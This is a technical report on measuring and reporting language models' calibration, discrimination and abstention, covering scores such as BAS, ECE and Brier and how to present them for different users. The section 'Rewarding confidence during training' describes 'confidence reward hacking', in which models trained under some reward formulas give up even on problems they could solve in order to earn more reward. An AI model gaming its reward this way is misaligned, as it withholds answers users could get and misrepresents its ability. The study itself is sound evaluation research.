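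More accurate models were much better at discrimination. The correlation between accuracy and the probability that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one was 0.83. That probability was 52% for Falcon 7B, the least accurate model, which is hardly better than guessing, and 86% for GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate. But the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was only −0.21 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.47).

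Plaut and colleagues concluded that, with the training methods of the time, discrimination would improve as models became more capable but calibration would not. But with only 14 models, a standard interval for the second correlation runs from about −0.67 to 0.36, so a substantial link was possible. The models are also several generations old, so we can't tell from these results how accuracy and calibration relate in current ones.

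Plaut and colleagues tested abstention by choosing a confidence cutoff for each model from just 20 graded questions and making the model abstain whenever its confidence was below the cutoff. At a penalty of 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 points per hundred questions, and Llama 3 70B's rose from 35.2 to 46.5. The miscalibration of the models' probabilities mattered little because the cutoff was set using the graded questions. At a penalty of 1, the strongest models gained much less. GPT-4 Turbo's score, for example, rose only from 73.3 to 73.6, since most of its answers were already worth giving.

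### Rare conditions in intensive care

Models that don't write text provide further evidence. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, studied models that predict which of 25 medical conditions an intensive-care patient has. The main model, MedFuse, combines hospital records with chest X-rays. The researchers rejected the predictions with the highest uncertainty and measured how well the rest separated patients with a condition from those without it. They averaged this selective performance over all cutoffs.

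MedFuse, a model that combines records and X-rays, was well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for patients who had the condition being predicted. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was about 2 percentage points overall, but 49 points among patients with the condition and 9 among the rest. Across the 25 conditions, a higher ECE among patients with the condition was associated with worse selective performance. The researchers found the same pattern in two other models that combined records and X-rays, and concluded that calibration on the rarer class predicts whether rejecting uncertain cases will help.

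Their measure of calibration makes this conclusion doubtful, because they select patients by true diagnosis before calculating the error for those with a condition. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and a model gives everyone a probability of 0.1. The model is perfectly calibrated, since 10% of the patients with that prediction have the condition. But the measured error is 90 percentage points among patients who have the condition, where the true share is 1, and 10 percentage points among the others, where the true share is 0.

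This error is therefore large whenever a condition is rare and the model can't detect it, even if the probabilities are calibrated. Poor detection would also lower selective performance, so the correlation, though real, may be due to weak discrimination rather than miscalibration.

The researchers also tried three ways of improving MedFuse, which give a cleaner comparison.

| Version of MedFuse | ECE (percentage points) | Selective performance |
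|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.08 | 0.705 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.97 | 0.705 |
| Extra weight on rare positive cases in training | 4.88 | 0.764 |
| Group-aware priors, another change to training | 8.31 | 0.729 |

Temperature scaling slightly improved ECE and left selective performance unchanged, as expected, because it preserves the order of the predictions. The other two methods made ECE much worse but improved selective performance. Performance without rejection stayed almost the same, between 0.739 and 0.743, so better predictions overall don't explain the gains. However, results varied widely around these averages, and Lechuga López and colleagues found that the improvements for single conditions were rarely statistically significant.

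### Training a model to choose its answers

Models differ in so many ways that a difference between their results can have many explanations. Training experiments start from one model and change one thing at a time. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* reports such experiments on Qwen3-14B, with results for both the model's decisions and its confidence. The researchers used 2,000 TriviaQA questions and thresholds (t) of 0.65 and 0.85. A right answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one lost t, and an abstention earned 0.

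The table gives averages over the two thresholds. "Discrimination" is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Method | Coverage | Wrong among answers | Score per question | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning, best of four versions | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | – | – |
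| Cutoff on the model's raw probability of "true" | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 | 0.779 | 0.314 |
| Cutoff on the same probability, recalibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 0.779 | 0.189 |
| Cutoff on a trained selector, recalibrated | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 0.852 | 0.154 |

The third and fourth rows show the effect of calibration alone. Recalibration kept the answers in the same order, so discrimination stayed at 0.779 and all of the improvement in the Brier score came from better calibration. Better calibration also improved the reliability score here, from −0.075 to 0.024. The model's raw probabilities had been too high, so too many answers had passed the cutoff, and after recalibration it answered far fewer questions.

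The selector ranked answers better than the recalibrated probability did, so it could release more correct answers at each threshold. The difference is clearest at a threshold of 0.85, which allows 15% of the released answers to be wrong. There, the recalibrated probability released two of 2,000 answers, both correct. The selector released about 21% of the 2,000, and 11% of those were wrong.

A control experiment supports this explanation. The researchers fitted a new correction to the original probability, using the same 8,000 graded answers they had used to train the selector, and the score stayed at 0.024. More graded examples didn't help when the method could only rescale that probability.

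On the second set of questions, NQ-Open, the selector scored −0.012, below a model that always abstains, even though it raised discrimination from 0.648 to 0.787 and improved the Brier score from 0.237 to 0.172. Only 57% of the answers it released were right, although the thresholds required at least 65% or 85%. The selector used its calibration from TriviaQA unchanged, so its confidence was too high for the new questions.

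### What reinforcement learning changed

In the same study, the researchers also trained the model itself by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. They ran four versions three times each. Coverage fell from 79% to between 28% and 46%, depending on the version.

The gains came largely from answering less. In the best version, right answers fell from about 45% of all questions to 22%, and wrong ones from 34% to 6%. Selective accuracy rose from 57% to 78%, so the model wasn't abstaining at random. But the researchers didn't measure the trained models' confidence, so the effect on calibration is unknown.

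The trained models also responded little to the threshold. When the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, coverage dropped by only 2.0 percentage points in the version trained with penalties matching the stated threshold, and by 2.2 points in a version trained with a fixed penalty.

One possible reason is the training method, which rewards each attempt at a question relative to other attempts at the same question. If every attempt gives an answer, raising the threshold lowers all their scores by the same amount, so the differences between them don't change. The model can learn from the threshold only on questions where some attempts answer and others abstain.

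With three runs per version, differences between versions were also too uncertain to interpret. Matching the penalty to the threshold raised the average score by 0.036, but the interval ran from −0.022 to 0.084.

### Rewarding confidence during training

Training can also use rewards that depend on both the answer and the model's stated confidence. Tan and colleagues compared such reward functions and showed that a small change in the formula can determine whether a model learns to be calibrated or to give up.

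One family of rewards combines correctness with the Brier score. If a model states a confidence c, it earns

1 − k(1 − c)² for a right answer, and −kc² for a wrong one,

where k sets the weight on calibration. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right earns most by stating c = p. Its average reward is then

p − kp(1 − p).

The model can also write something useless, state a confidence of 0 and score 0. If k = 1, an honest attempt scores p² on average, which is never less than 0, so trying is never worse than giving up. If k = 2, it scores p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below 0.5, so the model does better by giving up on difficult questions. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking.

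Qwen 2.5 3B was trained with these rewards on questions about a set of supplied articles, after two had been removed at random. The table shows accuracy at three levels of difficulty. The last reward is similar but uses a logarithm in place of the Brier score, and makes abstaining worthwhile when p is below about 0.65.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
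| Correctness and Brier score, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier score, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithm | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

As the formula predicts, accuracy hardly changed with k = 1. With k = 2, it fell by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones.

Training with k = 1 improved calibration with little change in accuracy. On BigMath, a collection of mathematics problems, the model trained only for correctness was clearly overconfident, while the model trained with k = 1 was well calibrated. On problems of medium difficulty, the overconfident model was 75.5% accurate and the calibrated model 74.8%. If both had answered every one of these problems, the reliability score at a penalty of 1 would have slightly favoured the overconfident model, by 51.0 to 49.6 points per hundred problems.

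Tan and colleagues count giving up as a wrong answer, but an answer-or-abstain test would count a reply such as "Unknown" as an abstention. The reward with k = 2 favours giving up when p is below 0.5, which is also the best policy on such a test at a penalty of 1. Giving up can therefore look like cheating under one grading rule even when it is the best policy under another.

Some models gave up much more often than the formula justified. On DeepMath-103K, another collection of mathematics problems, accuracy on the easy problems was 53% after training for correctness alone and almost exactly 0 after training with k = 2. The model must have given up even on problems it had a good chance of solving. On BigMath, the same reward caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. The formula shows when giving up earns more reward on average than answering, but it doesn't predict whether a model will learn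 to give up, or will do so only on the right questions.

### When training improves both

Training can improve both measures together. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) taught models to reason a second time after answering, and to end with a judgment of the answer. When the judgment was a confidence number, calibration improved, and selective accuracy at 90% coverage rose by an average of 5 percentage points on benchmarks that differed from the training questions.

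Such a gain can come from better answers as well as from better choices about which ones to give. A model that gets half of all questions right can raise its selective accuracy by at most 5.6 percentage points by declining a tenth of them, and only if it would have got all of those wrong. A rise of 5 points would require nearly perfect ranking, unless the answers had also improved. Such an improvement is plausible, because in the researchers' mathematics experiments, training models to judge their answers also made them better at solving the problems. Comparing accuracy at full coverage before and after training would show how much of the gain comes from better answers and how much from better choices.

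## Can one score capture both?

A reliability score does not take confidence into account, while expected calibration error (ECE) does not measure whether an answer was worth giving. Composite scores, such as the overall measure for EHQ-3000, combine separate results using a formula that somebody has to choose. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) instead derives a single score, the Behavioral Alignment Score, from the decision to answer or abstain.

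They ask a model for an answer and a confidence s, without offering it the option to abstain. They then calculate what someone would gain or lose by using that confidence to decide whether to accept the answer.

### Averaging over every threshold

At a threshold t, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) and abstaining earns 0. This is the usual penalty rule with the penalty L = t/(1 − t). The decision rule is to accept the answer if s is at least t.

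BAS averages the result over all thresholds from 0 to 1, giving each the same weight. An answer with confidence s counts at every threshold up to s and earns 0 above it. A right answer therefore contributes s, and a wrong one contributes

−∫₀ˢ t/(1 − t) dt = s + ln(1 − s),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Stated confidence | Contribution if right | Contribution if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
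| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | −1.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | −3.62 |
| 0.9999 | 1.00 | −8.21 |

A model's BAS is its average contribution per question. The best possible value is 1, and a model that always states a confidence of 0, which amounts to always abstaining, scores 0.

### Why honest confidence scores best

If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected contribution is

ps + (1 − p)(s + ln(1 − s)) = s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s).

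The slope of this expression with respect to s is (p − s)/(1 − s). It is positive when s is below p and negative when s is above p, so the expected score is highest at s = p. If a model states more than p, its answer is accepted at some thresholds where answering lowers the expected score, and if it states less than p, its answer is not accepted at some thresholds where answering would raise it.

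When an answer has an 80% chance of being right, overstating confidence lowers the average score much more than understating it by the same amount. Stating 0.8 gives an average score of 0.48, stating 0.61 gives 0.42, and stating 0.99 gives only 0.07.

Wu and colleagues present this asymmetry as the main difference from the Brier score and from log loss, another standard score for probabilities. In one of their examples, a model gets one question right and one wrong. Its Brier score and log loss are the same whether it states a confidence of 0.999 for both answers or 0.001 for both. Its BAS is −2.45 at 0.999 but almost exactly 0 at 0.001, because someone who follows a confidence of 0.001 hardly ever accepts an answer and so loses almost nothing.

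Models A and B from the earlier comparison show how BAS responds to both calibration and discrimination. B, which is overconfident but has better discrimination, had the higher reliability score at a penalty of 1. But the perfectly calibrated A has the higher BAS, at 0.174 compared with 0.127 for B. Recalibrating B raises its BAS to 0.273, above A's.

### Twelve models

Wu and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which newer models have since surpassed. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, the models scored from 0.39 to 0.76. On SimpleQA, every model scored below 0, and ECE ranged from 0.490 to 0.842. If all thresholds were equally likely, rejecting every SimpleQA answer would have been better than relying on the models' stated confidence.

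The table shows seven of the SimpleQA results.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.9% | 0.527 | −0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.6% | 0.490 | −0.63 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 12.0% | 0.585 | −0.66 |
| Grok-3 | 32.9% | 0.601 | −0.90 |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | 0.688 | −1.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | 0.681 | −2.97 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.9% | 0.842 | −3.86 |

Grok-3 was the most accurate of the twelve models but ranked only fifth on BAS. GPT-oss-120b got far fewer questions right than Llama 3.3 but had a much better BAS.

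Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium have similar accuracy and ECE, and they rank their answers about equally well. Their BAS values are far apart because Llama 3.3 gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 1. This has little effect on ECE. For example, if a model raises its confidence from 0.9 to 0.9999 on wrong answers that make up a quarter of the test, its BAS falls by 1.70, about the same as the difference between these two models, but its average confidence rises by only 0.025.

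The way Wu and colleagues asked for confidence also affected BAS. In a second experiment with five of the models, they asked for three candidate answers, with confidences that had to add up to 1, and kept the most likely one. Llama 3.3's BAS rose from −2.97 to −0.25 and GPT-4o mini's from −3.86 to −0.42, while accuracy and the ranking of answers barely changed. All five models still scored below 0.

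### Checking the four-question example

Wu and colleagues use an example to show that BAS can separate models with the same ECE. Two models each give two right answers followed by two wrong ones, and the reported "unbinned" ECE is 0.30 for both. The first model's confidences are 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, and its BAS is 0.32. The second model's confidences are 0.9, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.01, and its BAS is −0.45 because it is nearly certain of a wrong answer.

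That figure is the mean absolute difference between confidence and correctness, which isn't ECE. If a model gives 100 answers, each with a confidence of 0.7, and gets 70 right, its ECE is 0 but its mean absolute difference is 0.42. The mean absolute difference also rewards dishonesty, since the model could lower it to 0.30 by stating a confidence of 1 every time.

With ten equal-width bins, the first model's ECE is indeed 0.30. The second model's is about 0.20 if 0.9 and 0.99 fall in the same bin, because averaging with the two right answers partly offsets the confident mistake. ECE then ranks the second model as better, while BAS ranks it far lower, so the correct calculation supports BAS more strongly than the published one does. This result depends on the bin edges, since the second model's ECE is also 0.30 if 0.9 belongs to the bin below.

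### What recalibration achieved

Wu and colleagues then corrected the confidence of five models using isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as confidence rises. They fitted it to 1,000 graded SimpleQA questions and tested it on 1,000 others. The last column below gives the BAS of a model that states its overall accuracy p for every answer, which is

p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

calculated here from the accuracies in the main test.

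| Model | ECE before | ECE after | BAS before | BAS after | BAS of constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.886 | 0.036 | −3.86 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.642 | 0.060 | −0.66 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 0.607 | 0.017 | −0.88 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.681 | 0.015 | −2.97 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Phi-4 | 0.841 | 0.018 | −3.63 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Wu and colleagues call this a substantial improvement in reliability, and it is for someone who would otherwise have trusted the original numbers. But the corrected scores are all close to 0, the score for abstaining every time. They are also close to what each model would score by stating the same confidence for every answer, and most of the small differences are within the margins of error.

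Recalibration removed the large losses from overconfidence, but the models' confidence contained little information about which answers were right. If Llama 3.3 had separated its right answers perfectly from its wrong ones, its BAS would have equalled its accuracy, 0.194. Its actual BAS was 0.024, about 2% of the way from the score for constant confidence to that maximum.

This may also explain why so few graded examples were enough. With 50 graded questions instead of 1,000, GPT-oss-120b's corrected BAS was still about 0. Estimating a model's overall accuracy takes far fewer examples than learning to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

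### A high score without discrimination

Newer models show the same limit at higher accuracy. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) estimated whether AI agents running on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3 had completed software engineering and office tasks. In their method, a language model splits the claim that the agent succeeded into smaller claims, gives each a confidence based on the record of the agent's work, and multiplies the confidences together.

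The method had the best BAS on all three benchmarks. The table compares its best version with a constant confidence equal to the agents' average success rate.

| Benchmark | Success rate | Discrimination of best method | BAS of best method | BAS of constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 73.3% | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 39.2% | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| SkillsBench | 48.9% | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

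On all three benchmarks, always stating the average success rate would have done about as well. The comparison is a little unfair to King and colleagues, because their method needs no graded runs, whereas finding the average success rate does. Still, it shows that a method can have a BAS of 0.37 without any ability to tell successes from failures. Another method in the same test had a discrimination of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, and a BAS of 0.36.

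BAS did expose severe overconfidence. When King and colleagues simply asked GPT-5.6 Sol how likely the agent was to have succeeded, the model's BAS on EnterpriseOps-Gym was −2.48. It therefore makes sense to compare each BAS value with the value for constant confidence at the same accuracy, as well as with 0.

### How much each threshold should count

Weighting all thresholds equally is a choice, and it puts half the weight on penalties below 1, a tenth on penalties above 9 and a hundredth on penalties above 99. When a model gives a wrong answer with near-certainty, penalties above 99 account for 56% of its loss of 8.21. A user whose mistakes never carry penalties that high may get a ranking that depends mainly on situations they won't face.

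"Equal weighting" also depends on how the payoffs are scaled. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) shows that rescaling this payoff at each threshold t gives Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 1 − t. A right answer then earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. The best decision at each threshold stays the same, but the average over thresholds changes from BAS to (accuracy − Brier score)/2, and no single answer can lose more than 0.5.

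Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, had already used an average of this kind as a training reward. Their payoff ran from −1 to 1, and the average was correctness minus the squared error of the confidence. This is the reward Tan and colleagues tested with k = 1.

These choices can reverse a ranking, as models A and B show.

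| Method of averaging | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| BAS, all thresholds | 0.174 | 0.127 |
| BAS payoff, thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 only | 0.077 | 0.178 |
| Rescaled payoff, all thresholds | 0.125 | 0.171 |

Overconfidence hurts B's score mostly at thresholds between 0.9 and 0.99, so B gets the better score when the average excludes these thresholds or gives them less weight.

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues respond to this objection with weighted versions of BAS. They prove that reporting honest confidence remains the best policy under any weighting that is positive at all thresholds, because the weight multiplies the slope without changing where it is zero. They also rescored three models with weights that rise with the threshold. GPT-4o's score on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell from −5.06 to −13.61 under the steepest weighting. The models' order stayed the same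 on every benchmark, though three models are too few to show that weighting rarely matters. They keep equal weights as the default so that published scores are comparable.

Evaluators can also leave out irrelevant thresholds. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) derives versions of the Brier score and log loss that average only over a chosen range of thresholds. This suits a hospital or company that can put rough limits on how much harm an error would do, but two users with different ranges will get different rankings.

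A wrong answer with a confidence of exactly 1 contributes minus infinity to the score. Wu and colleagues therefore cap confidence at 0.9999, which makes −8.21 the lowest possible score. A cap of 0.999 would make it −5.91. King and colleagues report an average BAS of −13.87 for one method, which is impossible under the 0.9999 cap, so they must have handled answers with a confidence of 1 differently. Very negative scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same cap.

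### Other scores that combine confidence and decisions

*ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of scores that includes BAS as a special case. It assumes that the user rejects an answer whenever the probability of error exceeds the penalty for rejecting. Each score averages over all rejection penalties, with weights controlled by a setting n. Lower scores are better.

For open-ended questions, the score works out to 1 − BAS when n = 0 and to the error rate plus the Brier score when n = 1. As n grows, the score approaches the error rate alone, so confidence matters less and less. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 where a confident mistake would have severe consequences.

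One test of the scores used 455 trivia questions whose answers had been graded by hand. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it compared the model's stated confidence with the probability the model gave to the text of its answer. At n = 0, the text probability scored much better, at 0.213 against 0.503. At n = 1, the stated confidence scored slightly better, at 0.113 against 0.121. Someone choosing between the two would first have to decide how much a confident mistake matters.

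Shahnazari and colleagues intended their CWSA score to penalize overconfidence, but the score can reward it. CWSA uses a single threshold t and gives each accepted answer a weight of (s − t)/(1 − t), where s is the model's stated confidence. It adds the weight if the answer is right, subtracts it if the answer is wrong, and averages over accepted answers. At a threshold of 0.5, an answer with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.16 on average if the model states 0.7 and 0.40 if it states 1. Stating a confidence of 1 maximizes the expected score for any accepted answer that is more likely right than wrong.

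The paper's own simulation can't settle the question, because its labels don't match the usual meaning of calibration. The model labeled "overconfident" outscored the one labeled "calibrated" by 0.797 to 0.731 at a threshold of 0.5. But the "overconfident" model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.007, compared with about 0.13 for the "calibrated" model.

Other scores penalize some mistakes more than others. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 15,000 questions its own penalty for a wrong answer, estimated from language models' judgments of which failures would do the most and the least harm. It also deducts 2 points for declining a question that has an answer. When the penalty for a mistake is 9 points, this deduction lowers the confidence needed to justify answering from 0.9 to 0.7.

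Their score, UtilityAUC, averages the results of keeping a model's highest-ranked responses and replacing the rest with abstentions. It uses only the order of the responses, so miscalibration that leaves the order unchanged doesn't affect it. Lei and colleagues' main comparison of 20 models used no confidence numbers and ranked responses only by whether the model had answered. Gemini 3.6 Flash got fewer of the answerable questions right than GPT-5.6 Sol (62% versus 75%) but scored higher (0.823 versus 0.730), largely because it declined more of the questions that had no answer.

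### What a single score can rank

BAS assesses a model together with a rule that accepts or rejects its answers, so it doesn't measure the model's own decisions to abstain. The models Wang and colleagues tested often ignored their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer. Such a model could have a good BAS and still do badly on a test that lets it abstain.

Wu, Liu and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a threshold stated in each prompt. The model learned to abstain more often, but its abstention rate barely changed with the threshold. They then had the model state its confidence as a number and applied the threshold to it outside the model. BAS suits a system built this way, as long as the threshold controls which answers users see.

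Even for such a system, the score mixes accuracy, discrimination and calibration. A perfectly calibrated model that gets 42% of its answers right and always states a confidence of 0.42 has a BAS of 0.104, while an underconfident model that gets 95% right and always states 0.85 has a BAS of 0.755. Estienne and colleagues consider this mixing an advantage because users experience the answers and the confidence together. They also argue that measures of confidence alone, such as ECE and the Brier score, are not comparable between systems that give different answers.

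An evaluator with the individual results can split the BAS into three parts, much as Murphy did for the Brier score. The first is the BAS the model would get by always stating its overall accuracy. The second is the gain from stating each confidence group's true accuracy instead. The third is the loss from stating a confidence that differs from the group's true accuracy. The figures below are rounded.

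| Model | Constant confidence | Gain from discrimination | Loss from miscalibration | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.104 | 0.070 | 0 | 0.174 |
| B | 0.104 | 0.169 | 0.147 | 0.127 |
| B, recalibrated | 0.104 | 0.169 | 0 | 0.273 |

BAS correctly ranks A above B for someone who will use the confidence values exactly as stated and for whom every threshold is equally likely. But the totals of 0.174 and 0.127 don't show that B's confidence is more informative, or that an evaluator could use graded answers to correct B's weakness but not A's.

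## How to report the two together

Model A ranks its answers poorly, and model B's confidence is too high. Readers can see both faults only if the evaluator publishes the parts of the result separately. To do this, the evaluator needs the model's best answer to every question, its confidence in that answer, and whether it answered or abstained.

### Collecting the data

The evaluator first defines the confidence number, which should be the probability that the given answer is correct under the grader's rules. The prompt should explain this definition, give the scale, and state either the penalty for a wrong answer or the matching threshold. The test then has five steps.

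1. Ask each question with abstention allowed.
2. Ask for a confidence in each answer, always in the same words.
3. In a new conversation, repeat each question on which the model abstained, require a best guess, and ask for a confidence in that guess in the same words as before.
4. Grade all the answers together, without telling the grader which were forced or how confident the model was.
5. Repeat the first two steps at a second penalty, to see whether the model's decisions respond to the stakes.

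Step 3 uses a new conversation because an earlier "I don't know" may discourage the model from making a real guess. To check whether the forced prompt lowers accuracy, the evaluator can also use it on a sample of questions that the model chose to answer. If the model got 75% of these right at first but only 60% with the forced prompt, the prompt lowers accuracy, and the model probably knows more than its other forced answers show.

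The records might look like this.

| Question | First reply | Best answer comes from | Confidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer | First reply | 0.75 | Right |
| 2 | Abstention | Forced answer | 0.2 | Wrong |
| 3 | Abstention | No guess, even when forced | – | – |
| 4 | Refusal on policy grounds | – | – | – |
| 5 | Cut off mid-sentence | – | – | – |

Missing guesses, refusals and technical failures each need their own count. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, the EHQ-3000 study, lists the reason for each of the five records, out of 42,000, that could not be fully scored. When failures are common, they can greatly affect a model's rank. A third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were cut off, and it could have placed anywhere from sixth to fifteenth depending on how the study treated them.

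The evaluator should also say where the confidence came from. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, tested ten models that process video, sound and text. Some models provided a raw score for each of the five answer options, and others provided only the probability of the chosen option. These numbers are on different scales, so the researchers report calibration separately for each kind of number.

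Ideally, the evaluator publishes the whole file of records. At a minimum, the evaluator reports the number of answers and the number of right answers at each confidence value, separately for chosen and forced answers. For model A, that takes two lines: 40 chosen answers at 0.75, of which 30 were right, and 60 forced answers at 0.2, of which 12 were right. A reader can calculate every measure below from those two lines.

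### The minimum report

| What to publish | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|
| Shares of right, wrong and abstained questions | Taking a low error rate for knowledge when the model rarely answers |
| Selective accuracy, with coverage | Taking one right answer from one attempt for reliability |
| Penalty score at several penalties, beside a model that always abstains | Assuming that the top model is worth using, or that one ranking suits everyone |
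| Expected calibration error (ECE) on answered questions and with forced answers, with the bins and number of answers | Assuming that confidence is sound on questions the model declined, or comparing figures calculated differently |
| A measure of discrimination | Taking a constant confidence for an informative one |
| Brier score, beside the score for constant confidence | Judging confidence by calibration alone |
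| Intervals for all of these | Taking chance differences for real ones |

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"), the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. To draw the curve, an evaluator lowers a confidence cutoff step by step and plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted. The area is 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

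A risk-coverage curve uses the same order, from the most to the least confident answer, but shows the error rate among the answers a reader would receive at each level of coverage. Model A's error rate is 25% up to a coverage of 40%, then climbs to 58%. Model B's is 16% up to a coverage of 50%, then climbs to the same 58%, because both models get 42 questions right when forced to answer everything. The area under the curve is the average error rate across all coverage levels, 0.38 for A and 0.29 for B. This area shrinks when a model answers more questions correctly as well as when it ranks its answers better, so AUROC is the cleaner measure of discrimination when accuracy differs.

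Both curves assess the confidence numbers. Zong and colleagues also assess the decision to abstain, using no confidence numbers but forced answers, which the model gives when it may not abstain. They take the model's abstention rate on questions it would get wrong, add its answer rate on questions it would get right, and subtract 1. The result is 1 for perfect abstention and 0 if the model abstains equally often on both kinds of question.

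### The completed report for models A and B

The ECE figures below group answers by their exact confidence value. The intervals are 95% intervals for a test of 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, abstained | 30, 10, 60 | 42, 8, 50 | 0, 0, 100 |
| Coverage | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Selective accuracy | 0.75 (0.60 to 0.86) | 0.84 (0.71 to 0.92) | Undefined |
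| Score at a penalty of 1 | 20 (8 to 32) | 34 (22 to 46) | 0 |
| Score at a penalty of 3 | 0 (−21 to 21) | 18 (−3 to 39) | 0 |
| Score at a penalty of 9 | −60 (−116 to −4) | −30 (−81 to 21) | 0 |
| Forced answers right | 12 of 60 | 0 of 50 | – |
| Quality of abstention | 0.54 | 0.86 | – |
| ECE on answered questions | 0 | 0.15 | Undefined |
| Same, expected by chance if perfectly calibrated | 0.05 | 0.01 | – |
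| ECE with forced answers | 0 | 0.08 | – |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.93 | – |
| Brier score with forced answers | 0.171 | 0.079 | – |
| Same, for a constant confidence of 0.42 | 0.244 | 0.244 | – |

B's accuracy on its answers is probably between 0.71 and 0.92, well below its stated confidence of 0.99, so 50 answers are enough to establish that it is overconfident. A's measured ECE of 0 is weaker evidence that it is well calibrated, because its accuracy could be as low as 0.60, which would make its confidence of 0.75 too high by 0.15.

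The penalty scores become less certain as the penalty grows, because the score then depends mostly on a few wrong answers. At a penalty of 9, B's margin of error is about 51 points either way. Cutting it to 5 points would take about 10,000 questions.

B leads A by 14 points at a penalty of 1, but the totals don't show whether chance could explain the lead. The interval for the difference would run from −3 to 31 if the two models' results were unrelated from question to question, and from 7 to 21 if they overlapped as much as these counts allow. Only the question-by-question records can settle this, which is a strong reason to publish them.

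### Two readers choose

Someone writing a pub quiz might lose about as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, so the penalty is 1. They should choose B, since it gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones. B's inflated confidence does no harm if the quiz writer uses every answer it gives.

A newspaper's obituary desk might have a penalty of 9, so it needs answers that are at least 90% likely to be right. Neither model has a group of answers that accurate, and both score below 0 if the desk prints all their answers. If the desk prints only answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.9, it will still print B's eight errors but nothing from A. A is therefore safer if the desk relies on stated confidence, though the desk will have to look up every date itself.

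A desk that can grade some answers and correct the confidence values has a reason to prefer B. At a penalty of 4, the threshold is 0.8, and B's answers earn 10 points while A's lose 10.

### Ravikumar's proposals

In September 2026, Ravikumar proposed four changes to the benchmarks that rank language models. The first is to score right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and to publish the results under a range of error penalties so that developers can use the ranking that reflects how serious an error is for them.

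The second is to publish abstention rates beside accuracy. Ravikumar gives the example of two models that each have an accuracy of 0.85, one abstaining on 5% of questions and the other on 40%. The 0.85 must be selective accuracy, since a model that abstains on 40% of questions can't get 85% of all questions right. The first model therefore answers about 81% of all questions correctly and 14% wrongly, while the second answers 51% correctly and 9% wrongly.

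The third change is to report results by type of question. Some questions can't be answered by any model that lacks a clock or search tool, such as what time it is now in a named town. A benchmark can mark abstention on these as correct. Whether a model should abstain on an ordinary factual question depends on what that model knows, which is much harder to establish. Ravikumar suggests grouping these ordinary questions by subject or visible difficulty for now, and separating areas where errors do more harm, such as medicine.

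The fourth is to require calibration measures and a statement of how they were calculated. Ravikumar ranks models by penalty score and reports the calibration measure beside it as a check, without adding the two together.

Adding calibration and reliability scores together makes the ranking depend on their weights, as the EHQ-3000 results show. The composite score gives calibration a weight of 0.25, restraint 0.30, and avoiding plain wrong answers 0.45. Claude 5 Sonnet comes first with 0.813 and Claude 4.5 Haiku second with 0.804. If the weight on calibration fell to 0.22 and the other two kept their proportions, Haiku would come first. With no weight on calibration, Sonnet would drop to fourth. The researchers fixed the weights in advance and describe them as a judgment about how serious each kind of failure is, but a different reasonable judgment can put a different model first. The composite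 also has no value for a model that never gives a plain answer, because its calibration can't be calculated.

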